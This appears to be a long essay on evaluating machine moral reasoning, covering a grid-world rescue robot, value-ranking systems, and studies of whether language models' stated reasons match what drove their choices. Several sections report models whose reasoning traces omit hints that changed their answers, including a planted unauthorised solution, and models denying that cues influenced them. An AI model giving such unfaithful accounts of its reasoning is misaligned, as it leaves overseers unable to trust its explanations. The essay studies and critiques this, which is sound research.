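Dargasz ran the main test on a seven-by-seven grid. She trained one network to deliver the package, another to rescue people, and a third to predict which moves would push somebody off the bridge. A judge program then corrected the robot over 100 episodes. Dargasz had coded the judge to rank rescuing people above not pushing anyone off the bridge, and the robot learned both rules and that ranking.

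The robot delivered the package in all 1,000 test episodes. Somebody ended up in the water in 631 episodes, and the robot carried out a rescue in each of them. It detected a conflict between its two duties in 44 episodes and pushed somebody off the bridge 44 times. The matching counts suggest that it pushed people only where its ranking put the rescue first, and to that extent its reasons governed its behaviour.

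The reasons did not obviously govern the first robot well. For comparison, Dargasz trained a second robot by assigning numerical values to harm, using an algorithm by Rodriguez-Soto and others that sets the moral reward high enough to outweigh the reward for the delivery. Somebody fell into the water in 874 of its 1,000 episodes. The robot rescued people in all 874 and pushed nobody. It had learned that a swimmer in this world stays afloat long enough for it to wait one step while the bridge clears. It had also learned where a person walking along the shore would fall in, and it went there beforehand and waited.

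Dargasz regards both habits as overfitting, meaning that the robot had learned quirks of one small world that would mislead it elsewhere. That seems right about the ambush on the shore but less convincing about the pause at the bridge. A human rescuer who can see that a swimmer has a minute left ought to let the pedestrian pass first, and the reason-based robot can't take this into account because its reasons are facts without probabilities.

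She concedes the limitation, and her further tests show the harm it can lead to. She started the robot 1,000 times from a position where the two duties conflicted, and a collision now pushed the person in only half the time. When a swimmer had a 10 per cent chance of drowning at each step, the robot completed 761 rescues and pushed 456 people off the bridge. When the chance was 30 per cent, it completed 413 rescues and pushed 450 people off. It acted on the same ranking in both tests, so its justification would have been the same.

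On a larger grid with three bridges and four people, the rival method did not finish calculating the moral reward within a two-hour limit. The reason-based robot still carried out a rescue in nearly every episode that required one.

### Ranking actions by the values they serve

A system's reasons can be values rather than rules. *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS* (Badea, 2022) describes the Multi-valued Action Reasoning System. A designer lists the values at stake and marks each action +1 for a value it promotes, −1 for one it demotes and 0 otherwise. The designer also sorts the values into layers, and a higher layer always takes precedence over a lower one. In the version Badea calls the additive model, the system adds up each action's marks within the top layer and prefers the action with the higher total. If actions tie, it compares them on the next layer down.

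Badea's example is Hal, a diabetic who will die without insulin and could take some from Carla, who is also diabetic. If Hal's life is in its own layer above Carla's, he takes the insulin. If their lives share the top layer, each option promotes one life and demotes the other, so both options total zero. Property rights, in the layer below, then decide this question of life and death, and Hal does not take the insulin.

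The same can happen on the road. A car might rank the safety of oncoming drivers first, the cyclist's ease and the traffic rule joint second, and the passenger's time last. If the opposite lane is empty, neither crossing into it nor waiting behind the cyclist affects safety. Crossing promotes the cyclist's ease and demotes the rule, and waiting does the reverse, so the second layer is tied as well. The passenger's time then decides, and the car crosses because the passenger has a meeting. Someone might approve of the manoeuvre and still be surprised by the reason for it.

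When marks are added up, two modest considerations can together outweigh a third in the same layer. In Dargasz's robot, which ranks defaults, a single higher-ranked default would defeat any number of lower-ranked ones. However, the marks don't record the facts behind them. The result shows that crossing serves the cyclist's ease, but not what was making her uneasy, because somebody already made that judgement when they entered the +1.

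Badea wants the system to make "the decision which we want it to", and suggests using it to find which orderings of values give the desired answer to a dilemma. This is a sensible way to study moral views, but it would be circular as a way to justify a choice. If we pick an ordering because it gives the answer that the car should cross, the ordering can't also be evidence for that answer.

### Limits of the justification

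Baum and colleagues call an action internally justified if the reasons the agent *has* favour it overall, and externally justified if the reasons there actually *are* favour it. The architecture alone can provide only internal justification. If nobody has taught the car about hidden driveways, it will cross the line in front of one, and that action will be internally but not externally justified.

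A great deal therefore depends on the judge. In the bridge tests, the judge was a program with prewritten moral rules, so the tests show that the robot can learn what it is taught, but not that the lesson was right. Dargasz admits that writing the judge's rules in advance fits poorly with the aim of avoiding a fixed moral theory. She would prefer human judges, but she doesn't think just any group should be able to impose its convictions, and she worries that relying on public opinion would make popularity the test of a good reason. She suggests involving ethicists and starting the module with reasons that many ethical theories accept. Neither would obviously settle the cyclist case, where the interviewed specialists disagreed about what the car should do.

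Another weakness is how the module gets its facts. In the grid world, the software simply supplies the fact that somebody is on the bridge. On a road, a trained network would have to infer from camera images that a cyclist is uneasy, and the module would accept this without checking it. If the cyclist swerves round a pothole and the network classifies this as unease, the car overtakes because of unease that the cyclist doesn't feel, even though the module's derivation contains no error.

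The step from duty to movement can also be learned. Baum and colleagues assumed that the program already contains the steps that carry out each duty. Dargasz had to train networks for this, and they could fail while the reasons stayed intact. In one test, she trained the robot in a world with two bridges and a person always standing on the left one, then moved the person to the right one. The network that predicts collisions had not learned that the right bridge could be dangerous, and the robot pushed the person off 438 times in 1,000 episodes without detecting a single conflict. Retraining that network stopped the pushing, but the robot then delivered its package in only 586 of 1,000 episodes because the route-planning network still directed it to the right bridge. Every delivery succeeded only after Dargasz retrained that network too.

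Even a well-trained network may apply a duty differently from the judge. The programmed judge required the robot to keep off a bridge while somebody else was on it. The robot's rewards had trained it only not to push anyone, so it walked onto the bridge and stopped short of a collision. Both systems used the same reason but applied different standards for respecting it. A car and its judge could likewise both treat cyclists' need for room as a reason but use different distances.

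Jahn and colleagues add a guard that checks each proposed action against what the moral module permits. In the therapy example, it would reject a call meant to report the danger if the number didn't belong to an emergency service. A phone number is easy to check, but it is much harder to tell from the first turn of the wheel whether a car is beginning a considerate overtake. They accept that in some settings the guard's check will be "probabilistic at best".

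## Whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced the choice

Dargasz's robot computed its duties from stored rules, so a printout of the derivation showed how it reached them. A language model has no such derivation to print. If it is asked why the automated car should or shouldn't overtake the cyclist, it writes an explanation using the same ability that would let it argue for the opposite answer on request.

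A model's explanation of its choice may not be faithful to what produced the choice. Many current models write a thinking trace, which is intermediate text, before the final answer. The trace can leave out something that mattered, though it still seems to be better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because the model produces its answer with the trace as part of its input. Outsiders often don't see the traces of commercial models. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, a collection of moral dilemmas for testing models, note that companies tend to release a generated summary of the trace, which they treat as a kind of "self-report".

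### Change one thing and ask again

Nobody can yet reliably read the causes of a choice out of a large network's internal numbers, so researchers mostly test faithfulness from outside:

1. Give the model a case and record its choice.
2. Change one factor, leave everything else as it was, and ask again, often enough to rule out random variation.
3. If the choice changes, the factor influenced it.
4. Check whether the explanation mentions the factor and gives it a part in the decision.

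Suppose a language model advises the car, and someone adds to the description that the passenger is a director of the company that made the car. The advice changes from waiting to crossing, but the explanation mentions only the cyclist's unease. Every sentence in the explanation may be true of the road, but the explanation is unfaithful because it omits the detail that changed the advice, which was the passenger's position at the company.

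The test can detect only influences that someone thought to vary, so passing it is weak evidence of faithfulness. It can also make a faithful explanation look unfaithful. If the cyclist's unease and the passenger's lateness would each have been enough to produce the decision to cross, removing the unease doesn't change the decision, even though an explanation that cites it may be right.

A more demanding version of the test is whether someone who reads the explanation can predict what the model would do in the altered case. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a way to train models to give explanations that allow this. In one example, a physics question came with a planted comment that marked a wrong answer as correct. The trained model wrote that the marked answer "seems wrong physically" and then openly deferred to it. Its answer was wrong,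 but its trace was faithful because a reader could tell what the model would have answered without the comment.

### How often traces leave out what mattered

The best-known measurements come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the solution. The researchers kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer and counted how often its trace acknowledged using the hint. The figure was 25 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek's R1.

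The rates were lower, at 20 and 29 per cent, for the hints that would be most troubling for a model to use, such as the stolen solution. Claude's unfaithful traces left out the hint even though they were longer on average than its faithful ones. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rate at first, but the rate levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on a harder set.

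Both models date from early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how current models compare. The set-up also makes it easy for a trace to leave out what influenced the answer, because a model can use a hint that gives the answer away without writing anything down. A calculation with many steps is difficult to do without leaving some of it in the text. Moral choices often look more like using a hint, since a detail such as "the passenger is a director" can tip a decision without any intermediate steps.

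### Verdicts that move for no moral reason

Several studies have done the first half of the test on moral questions. They vary something that could not be a normative reason for any verdict and check whether the verdict changes.

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed short stories before moral scenarios. The stories were pleasant (such as a picnic), neutral (getting ready for work) or unpleasant (a foul smell). Each was followed by the word "Later" and an unrelated choice, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Unpleasant stories made models less likely to choose the action that followed a common moral rule. In the worst case, the probability of choosing that action fell by an average of more than 30 percentage points in scenarios where one action was clearly better.

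That figure is for Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, and it overstates the effect of the emotion, because pleasant and neutral stories also lowered this model's scores. Across all the models, the largest average drop from an unpleasant story, compared with a neutral one, was more than 10 points. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, was mostly unaffected. The result is therefore a reason for concern about small models, which a manufacturer might well want to run inside a car, but it is much weaker evidence about the best models.

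Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and for two of them the effect grew. Letting them reason first reduced the effect but didn't remove it. One trace from the small model Qwen3-4B shows how a story about an untidy roommate entered the reasoning. The model wrote, "so maybe the user is in a bad mood", then considered what someone in a bad mood would be likely to do. This is a poor reason for a moral verdict, but it appears in the trace, so a reader could object to it.

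Some influences are much less likely to appear in a trace. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' responses. They concluded that earlier findings about these models' moral preferences could not be upheld.

The wording of the question also affects the answer. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 problems, 13 of them moral dilemmas, to four models and 285 Americans. In the dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Unlike the human participants, they also tended to answer "no" however the researchers framed the question. In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, your roommate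 has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model with this tendency answers no both when asked whether you should leave the call to help and when asked whether you should stay on the call instead of helping.

A model advising the car could do the same. Asked "Should the car cross the line?", it might say no and give a paragraph on the purpose of solid lines. Asked "Should the car stay behind the cyclist?", it might also say no and give a paragraph on the cyclist's unease. Either paragraph might be persuasive, but neither would mention that the question's wording made a "no" more likely.

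In a final study, Cheung and her co-authors compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained to be a chatbot had both biases, while the version without that training, and another trained on data from psychology experiments, did not. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, quotes Maier attributing the biases to training models towards what companies and users consider good behaviour. This explanation rests on one family of models, but if it is right, people who rate answers by how good they sound can't be relied on to catch the biases, because each answer sounds fine by itself.

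Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) found in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* that having models deliberate explicitly made their verdicts only somewhat more stable.

### What models write about the influence

Completing the test also requires examining the explanations. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) had models choose which of two groups of people to save, with and without an added cue. The cue was usually one sentence, such as a report that survey respondents preferred saving one of the groups. Across this task and two others, the cues moved the models' choice rates by 12 to 18 percentage points on average. Some cues favouring one group led a model to save the other group more often.

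The researchers then asked the models whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence them and whether it had worked. In 78 per cent of the trials drawn from significant backfires, the model correctly identified the cue but wrote that it had made no difference. GPT-5.2 did this in many trials. DeepSeek's V3.2 seldom backfired, but when it did, it wrote in 92 per cent of cases that the cue had pushed it the other way, so language models don't inevitably deny a cue's influence.

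The 78 per cent is not a rate of false statements. Suppose a cue raises the share of trials in which the model saves the young group from 50 to 70 per cent. In about 50 of those 70 trials per hundred, the model would have made the same choice without the cue, so it is telling the truth when it denies that the cue affected its choice. But it can't truthfully claim that the cue never matters. The follow-up question also came after the choice, so the model was interpreting a transcript. When models wrote traces before choosing, the traces accompanying backfires typically contained explicit reasoning about fairness or discrimination, which suggests that the models were resisting the cue and overcorrecting.

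A reasoning trace can contain an influence on the model's choice and still be hard to use as evidence of it. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer, without saying why. On moral questions, the strongest version of this message made the models abandon their first answer about 37 per cent of the time, rising to about 51 per cent when they reasoned briefly before answering. They also sorted 500 traces in which a model had given in to a misleading message. On factual questions, 35 per cent of the traces reached the right conclusion before the final answer contradicted it, so a careful reader could catch the mismatch. On moral questions, only 16 per cent did. In another 82 per cent, the message had distorted the reasoning itself, so the trace contained no sound conclusion to compare with the answer.

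This category seems to include both traces that cite the experts openly and traces that argue for the experts' answer without citing them, so it doesn't show how often traces are unfaithful. The paper's main claim, that models can't tell good moral pressure from bad, is even less well supported. Before any pressure, the models matched the benchmark's moral answers 50 per cent of the time, which is what guessing would achieve on two-option questions. If a model's answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, there is little reason to expect it to yield more readily to pressure towards the benchmark's answers. The finding that a bare endorsement overturns so many moral answers is better supported.

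In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared the reasons that 13 models gave in classic dilemmas with the actions they chose. The two were broadly aligned (Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.61), but some models gave reasons at a higher level of moral development than the researchers associated with their actions. The researchers call this "moral decoupling". The levels come from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who assigned them to people's reasons and found that people at the same level could choose either option in a dilemma. An action therefore has no obvious level of its own, and the mismatch may partly result from the scoring. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the stated reasons produced the choice, because a model that always invented a suitable reason after choosing would also match perfectly.

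Even small unmentioned influences can matter in decisions about individual people. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) searched for factors that changed models' decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions without appearing in the models' reasoning. In hiring, five of seven models favoured female candidates without gender appearing in their reasoning. The effects were 3 to 5 per cent, but an employer who read the reasoning would see no sign of them.

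### People misreport their reasons too

Psychologists ran much the same test on people decades before language models existed. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. Shoppers picked the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about position directly, virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them.

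Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often infer the causes of their choices from common knowledge of what usually leads people to choose things, rather than observing those causes directly. As evidence, they noted that people who only heard a description of an experiment tended to name the same causes as its participants. Something similar might be true of language models, whose training text contains many choices accompanied by the reasons people usually give for them.

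The evidence about moral judgments is more disputed. Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy (2000) told students a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, with contraception, in secret and with no ill effects. Many students condemned it by citing harms that the story ruled out. When the interviewer pointed this out, they gave up those reasons but still condemned the act. Haidt and his colleagues called this *moral dumbfounding* and took it as a sign that the verdict had come first. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) objected that many people simply don't believe the story's assurances. Someone who still expects such an affair to damage a family has a reason, and it may well be the one that produced the verdict.

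Experiments on *choice blindness* avoid this difficulty because the researchers know which view the person started with. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) had 160 people rate their agreement with moral statements, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime. A trick with the paper form then reversed the meaning of two statements while leaving the ratings in place. When the researchers asked people to explain their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view. About half argued clearly for the opposite of what they had first marked, so those arguments can't have produced the original ratings.

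So an unfaithful explanation isn't enough to show that a machine is doing something alien to human moral life. But the fact that people also give unfaithful explanations isn't enough to excuse the machine, because people can be held to the reasons they state. Suppose a driver tells her passengers that she crossed the line because the cyclist was uneasy. When she is behind another uneasy cyclist the next week, they can remind her of what she said, and she may feel bound by it even if her real motive the first time was impatience. A language model that starts each journey afresh isn't bound by what it wrote on the last one, unless somebody has built it to be.

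### Evidence about the choice, or a case for it

An investigator who asks why the car crossed, or what it will do behind the next cyclist, wants evidence about the process that produces its choices. An unfaithful explanation is useless for this purpose, and it may do harm by leading the investigator to examine how the car detects unease when the problem is how it treats directors.

The investigator can still use a trace to decide what to test. A remark about the passenger's position in the company is a good reason to test whether that position affected the choice. The absence of such a remark is little reassurance, because the traces in Chen and colleagues' experiments usually omitted the hint that had changed the answer. To claim that the car crossed *because* of the cyclist's unease, the manufacturer needs to show by trial, and not just by quoting the trace, that the car would have waited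 behind a relaxed cyclist in otherwise identical conditions.

Someone deciding whether crossing is right can instead check the explanation against the road, however the text came about. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, assess models largely in this way. They think the sceptical studies, including those on distractors and amplified biases, have overstated their conclusions, and they ask whether the considerations a model lists belong in a good moral analysis. A model could do very well on that measure even if all its explanations were unfaithful.

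To check the stated reasons, however, the reader needs some evidence that is independent of the system. If only the car's own statement shows that the cyclist was uneasy, the reader must again rely on how the car produced that statement. A fluent advocate can also leave out a hidden driveway without writing anything false, so the reader has to look for missing considerations as well as wrong ones.

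Even a justification that survives all this supports only one manoeuvre. The car may have been right to cross the line with the director on board. With a junior clerk on board and an equally uneasy cyclist ahead, it might wait and justify that choice equally well. Where the reasons permit both options, both justifications could be sound, and someone who checked them one at a time would approve each. They would have to compare the two journeys to see that the car saves time for directors but not for clerks.

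## Comparing machine moral reasoning with human moral reasoning

Someone who checks a car's justification against the situation on the road still has to decide how good the justification needs to be. Perfection seems too much to ask, and the specialists who discussed the cyclist disagreed about the right answer. Researchers have therefore often used people as the standard, comparing what a machine writes about a moral case with what a student, a newspaper ethicist or a philosopher writes about it.

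### The moral Turing test

In Alan Turing's test, a judge questions a person and a computer, and the computer passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral version in 2000, in which the judge reads only discussion of moral questions. If judges can't tell the machine's contributions from the human's, the machine meets at least some definitions of moral intelligence. In the cyclist case, a judge would read a human driver's reasons and the car's reasons for crossing the line, and guess which were the car's.

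The moral Turing test is attractive because the judge doesn't need to know the right answer. But Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) explain in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* that a machine can fail by being noticeably better than the human. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore suggested a comparative version, in which the judge says which set of responses is more moral and the machine passes if its responses are at least as good as the person's.

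Arnold and Scheutz objected in 2016 to the moral Turing test's reliance on imitation. A machine could pass by deceiving the judge or by reasoning as inadequately as people often do. It might also have to perform below its abilities. A car that can keep a precise distance from a cyclist, for example, shouldn't have to drive less steadily to seem human. Arnold and Scheutz proposed that designers instead verify the system by building transparent, accountable reasoning processes that reliably indicate in advance how it will perform.

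The comparative version avoids the complaint about holding machines back, but a judge can still mistake a persuasive answer for a good one. Verification would be better where it is possible. Dargasz's robot comes close to allowing this, since anyone can read its stored rules, but nobody can yet read a large language model that way. Even a complete proof that a car always ranks the cyclist's unease above the solid line wouldn't show that it *should*. Somebody has to assess the reasons, so comparisons with people are useful even for a system whose workings we can inspect.

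### What readers preferred

Moor thought a machine's justifications would be evidence of competence if they were as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers. Aharoni and colleagues came close to making this comparison. They asked 68 students in an introductory philosophy course to explain why each of ten acts was or wasn't wrong. Five were moral transgressions, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Raters picked out the best student answers. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, answered the same questions, and the researchers kept its first attempt at each.

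A sample of 286 American adults then compared the ten pairs of answers on ten qualities, without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They preferred GPT-4's answers on seven qualities, including intelligence, fairness, trustworthiness and how much they agreed with the answer. Their ratings showed no significant difference in compassion, emotion or bias.

The preference for GPT-4 was consistent but modest. Scores for each quality ranged from −10, for someone who chose the computer every time, to +10, for someone who always chose the student. The largest average preference was for intelligence, at about −3, which means people chose GPT-4 in roughly three more of the ten pairs than they chose the student. For fairness, the difference was about one pair.

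When the researchers revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair, 80 per cent of the participants identified the computer's answer more than half the time. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one. *A moral Turing test* (2026) reports newer experiments in which people also distinguished human from machine justifications at better than chance, though with less than 75 per cent accuracy. Neither figure is strong evidence about the quality of the reasons, because a reader might recognise the car's justification just from writing that is tidier than a driver's.

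The best answers from 68 undergraduates aren't a very demanding standard. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) also used a professional one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, people in the first study rated a GPT model's explanations as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than those of ordinary participants, though the differences were small. The second study took 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Nine hundred people rated his advice and GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o scored higher for moral correctness, trustworthiness, thoughtfulness and accuracy. The ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that one should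 treat such findings with skepticism, given how difficult the column's questions are.

### Fluency, length and the reader's eye

These ratings measure *perceived* quality, a word Dillion and colleagues use in their title, and a passage can seem better for reasons unrelated to its moral content. In the earlier study, GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' averaged 324, even though the researchers had told GPT-4 to keep its answers short. When participants were asked afterwards how the two kinds of answer differed, about 70 per cent mentioned length and about 70 per cent mentioned word choice.

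The student and GPT-4 gave much the same reasons in their answers about the gunpoint robbery, but GPT-4's answer sounds more like that of someone who has studied ethics. The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man and taken a hard-working person's money to feed an addiction. GPT-4 wrote that he had violated the passer-by's right to safety and personal autonomy, and that spending the money on drugs would perpetuate a cycle of harm. Both answers focus on what the robber did to the victim and what he wanted the money for. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply to the study, attributes GPT-4's higher ratings to style.

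Aharoni and colleagues concede that style may have played a part, but say it is hard to separate from content. This is partly true. "The cyclist keeps looking over her shoulder because we are two metres behind her" is longer than "the cyclist is uneasy", and it is a better reason because a critic can check it. "We are infringing the cyclist's autonomy" is also longer, but it adds no fact about the road.

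Researchers can try to hold style constant. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes a pilot comparison on twenty of Appiah's dilemmas in which GPT-4 first received one of his replies as a sample, so that differences in style wouldn't explain which advice people found more useful. But the sample might also have shown the model how Appiah approaches a problem. A more direct check would be to have readers compare a polished justification that omits the hidden driveway with a clumsy one that mentions it. If they preferred the polished one, their ratings would be a poor guide to whether the car should cross.

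### From verdicts to separate skills

Prose style matters less when researchers compare only verdicts. A team led by Matthew Grizzard compared the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with predictions from two OpenAI models, the newer of which was GPT-4o. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that the predictions correlated highly with people's ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. Both findings can be true because a correlation shows only whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. The models tended to rate bad actions as worse than people did and good actions as better, which mostly preserves their order.

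Even a perfect match would reveal little about reasoning. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, doubt that matching human judgements is an adequate test of moral competence. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, make the point with arithmetic: a program that predicted exactly how people answer sums would reproduce their mistakes too, and nobody would call it good at mathematics. They divide moral competence into five skills instead. In the cyclist case, these would be:

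1. picking out the features that matter, such as the cyclist's unease and the solid line;
2. deciding how much each one matters;
3. explaining why each one matters, for example that the line protects oncoming drivers;
4. combining these reasons into an overall judgement about crossing;
5. noticing what else one would need to know, such as whether the hedge hides a driveway.

In the first experiment, six models and 22 members of the public answered questions about twelve short cases from published research. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025 and included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers chose the best human answer for each case, and 590 raters compared pairs of answers on each of five skills. No model did significantly worse than the humans on any skill. GPT-4o had the largest advantage at picking out relevant features, with a coefficient that implies it would beat the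 human answer about 58 per cent of the time.

The researchers suspected that these cases were too easy. The models might have seen them in training, and cases written for journals usually leave out irrelevant details. "A car is behind an uneasy cyclist on a road with a solid line" gives only the facts that matter. A real drive also includes the song on the radio, the colour of the van in front and a gap in the hedge, and a driver has to recognise that only the gap matters morally.

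The second experiment used twelve unpublished cases adapted from everyday narratives, which GPT-4o had rewritten to remove morally loaded language. The cases mixed relevant features with irrelevant details. Professional philosophers and a new group of 22 members of the public also answered. This time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did significantly worse than the public at identifying the relevant features. Claude's chance of beating the human answer was about 41 per cent, compared with about 53 per cent in the first experiment. Claude and Gemini were also worse at weighting the features. The other three models were not significantly worse at either skill, and no system differed significantly from the public at explaining why features mattered or at reaching a conclusion.

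Irrelevant detail may have caused the decline, but the experiments also differed in other ways. The cases were new to the models, different people supplied the human answers, and most of the raters now lived in Britain rather than North America. Since the human answers set the zero point, better ones would lower every model's score even if the models had not changed. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage, because it had edited the cases it was tested on. A better experiment would give the same model each case with and without the irrelevant detail and compare its answers.

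Style is a smaller worry here than in the studies of whole passages. Kilov and colleagues didn't control for it, and they suggest that future studies could have models rewrite the human answers, or the reverse. But Claude presumably wrote in much the same style both times, so style alone can't easily explain why it did well and then badly. The result is decent evidence that tidy cases overstate a model's ability. Stronger models have since replaced all six, so it is weak evidence about any model that a manufacturer would choose now.

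The philosophers' results raise more doubt about the whole method. Nine specialists in moral philosophy supplied the expert answers, and raters didn't prefer their answers to the public's on any skill. Perhaps training in ethics doesn't help much with everyday cases. The researchers had also picked the best of several public answers for each case, so the philosophers' answers weren't compared with typical public ones. But lay raters may also be unable to recognise expert moral reasoning, in which case their preference for GPT-4o over Appiah is weaker evidence than it seemed. The raters also didn't agree very closely. On average, about 73 per cent of them sided with the majority on each comparison, while random votes in groups of that size would produce a little over 60 per cent.

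Galatolo and colleagues (2025) divide the ability differently and score deductive and abductive moral reasoning. Deduction starts from a principle and the facts and reaches a verdict. For example, if drivers shouldn't frighten cyclists, and following a cyclist this closely frightens her, then the car shouldn't stay this close. Abduction starts from a situation and looks for the consideration that best explains it. A driver who feels that this is a bad place to overtake, and then works out that the gap in the hedge is probably a driveway, has reasoned abductively. A car that could only deduce would need someone else to supply its starting principles and facts.

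### Performance and competence

All these tests examine what a system produces. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and several co-authors argue that acceptable outputs are not enough. They distinguish *moral performance*, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

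A car that crosses for a company director but not for a junior clerk may perform well while the director is on board, but it lacks competence, and nobody could predict from that journey what it will do on the next. Haas and colleagues therefore think competence matters for predicting a model's behaviour, as well as for public trust. UAB, co-author Joshua May's university, quotes the paper as calling proof of competence "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

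The paper also explains why the evidence is hard to get. Moral decisions depend on a mixture of moral and non-moral considerations whose relevance changes with context. The cyclist's exact speed, for instance, matters much more if the law allows drivers to cross the line for very slow cyclists. People also hold different moral views, and a company may deploy one model worldwide. This is a problem for every test that uses human judgment as the standard, because someone has to choose which people to include. Most of the raters in the studies by Aharoni's and Kilov's teams lived in North America or Britain.

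Haas and colleagues call for a suite of adversarial and confirmatory evaluations. On a natural reading, an adversarial evaluation tries to expose a system that only looks competent, for example by putting the director in the car or describing the cyclist in unfamiliar words. A confirmatory evaluation looks for evidence that the system responds to the right considerations, for example by checking that the car waits if the cyclist is relaxed and crosses if she is uneasy.

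Some results suggest that the distinction matters in practice. Zhu and Lazar asked models to list the points that a good analysis of a dilemma should cover, as philosophers had done for *MOREBENCH*. Three leading models' lists captured 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' content. The small model Llama 3.2 3B captured 81 per cent, yet its moral choices shifted the most of any model's after an unrelated story about something like a foul smell. So a model can identify most of what matters in a dilemma, and something irrelevant can still change its verdict. Zhu and Lazar treat list-writing as evidence of moral knowledge, and regard organising that knowledge into a sound answer as a further ability.

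### Whether people would meet the same demand

The stocking shoppers and the choice-blindness experiment suggest that people might well fail. Hardly anyone is competent if competence requires that irrelevant factors never influence a verdict.

One can read Haas and colleagues' definition less strictly, taking "based on morally relevant considerations" as a matter of degree. A driver who usually slows down for nervous cyclists would then be competent even if she is less patient when she is hungry, and a model would deserve the same allowance. We could fairly ask how often irrelevant factors change a model's choices, and by how much, compared with people facing the same cases. Few of the studies above measured this for both models and people.

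The same behaviour is better evidence about a person than about a machine. An examiner who watches a learner driver leave room for a cyclist can infer a good deal about how she will treat a child on a scooter, because examiners know what people tend to notice and how they tend to go wrong. Nobody has that background knowledge about a new model, which might leave room for the cyclist but misclassify the scooter as luggage. This is a reasonable justification for giving models adversarial moral tests that human drivers don't have to take, though a defender of the models might still call it a double standard.

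Scale also matters. A bad driver endangers the cyclists on her own route, while a flaw in one model could simultaneously affect every car that runs it. That justifies asking for more evidence of the model's competence than of the driver's, even if both must meet the same standard.

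## Counting and weighting moral considerations

A manufacturer that wants evidence about thousands of roads needs a score that a person or program can work out for each case, because it can't ask a panel of readers to rate every justification its model writes. The simplest score is a count of the moral considerations an answer mentions. An answer that mentions the cyclist's unease, the solid line and the passenger's meeting would get three points, and an answer that mentions only the meeting would get one.

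### When two reasons are really one

Counting considerations requires telling them apart, and the number of sentences is a poor guide to the number of considerations. "The cyclist is uneasy" and "She keeps looking over her shoulder" together give only one reason to overtake, because the glances matter only as evidence of the unease. "She is uneasy and our passenger is late" gives two reasons in one sentence.

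A plausible test is whether each consideration would keep its force without the other. The passenger's lateness would still matter if the cyclist were relaxed, but her glances wouldn't matter if she were only checking for a friend. The test doesn't settle every case, because the right count can depend on which moral theory is used. Suppose the cyclist has a child on the back of her bicycle. A utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone, and so would count the risk to the cyclist and the risk to the child as two considerations. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism compares the strongest complaints that individuals could make without adding them together, so a second person at risk need not strengthen the case against a close pass.

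Even if everyone agreed on how many reasons an answer contains, the count would be a poor measure of quality. An answer can give nine good reasons to cross the line but omit the approaching motorcycle, or include every relevant fact without explaining which should prevail. If only quantity earns points, a model can also raise its score by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of the van in front, or by repeating a point, such as describing the cyclist as uneasy, anxious and uncomfortable.

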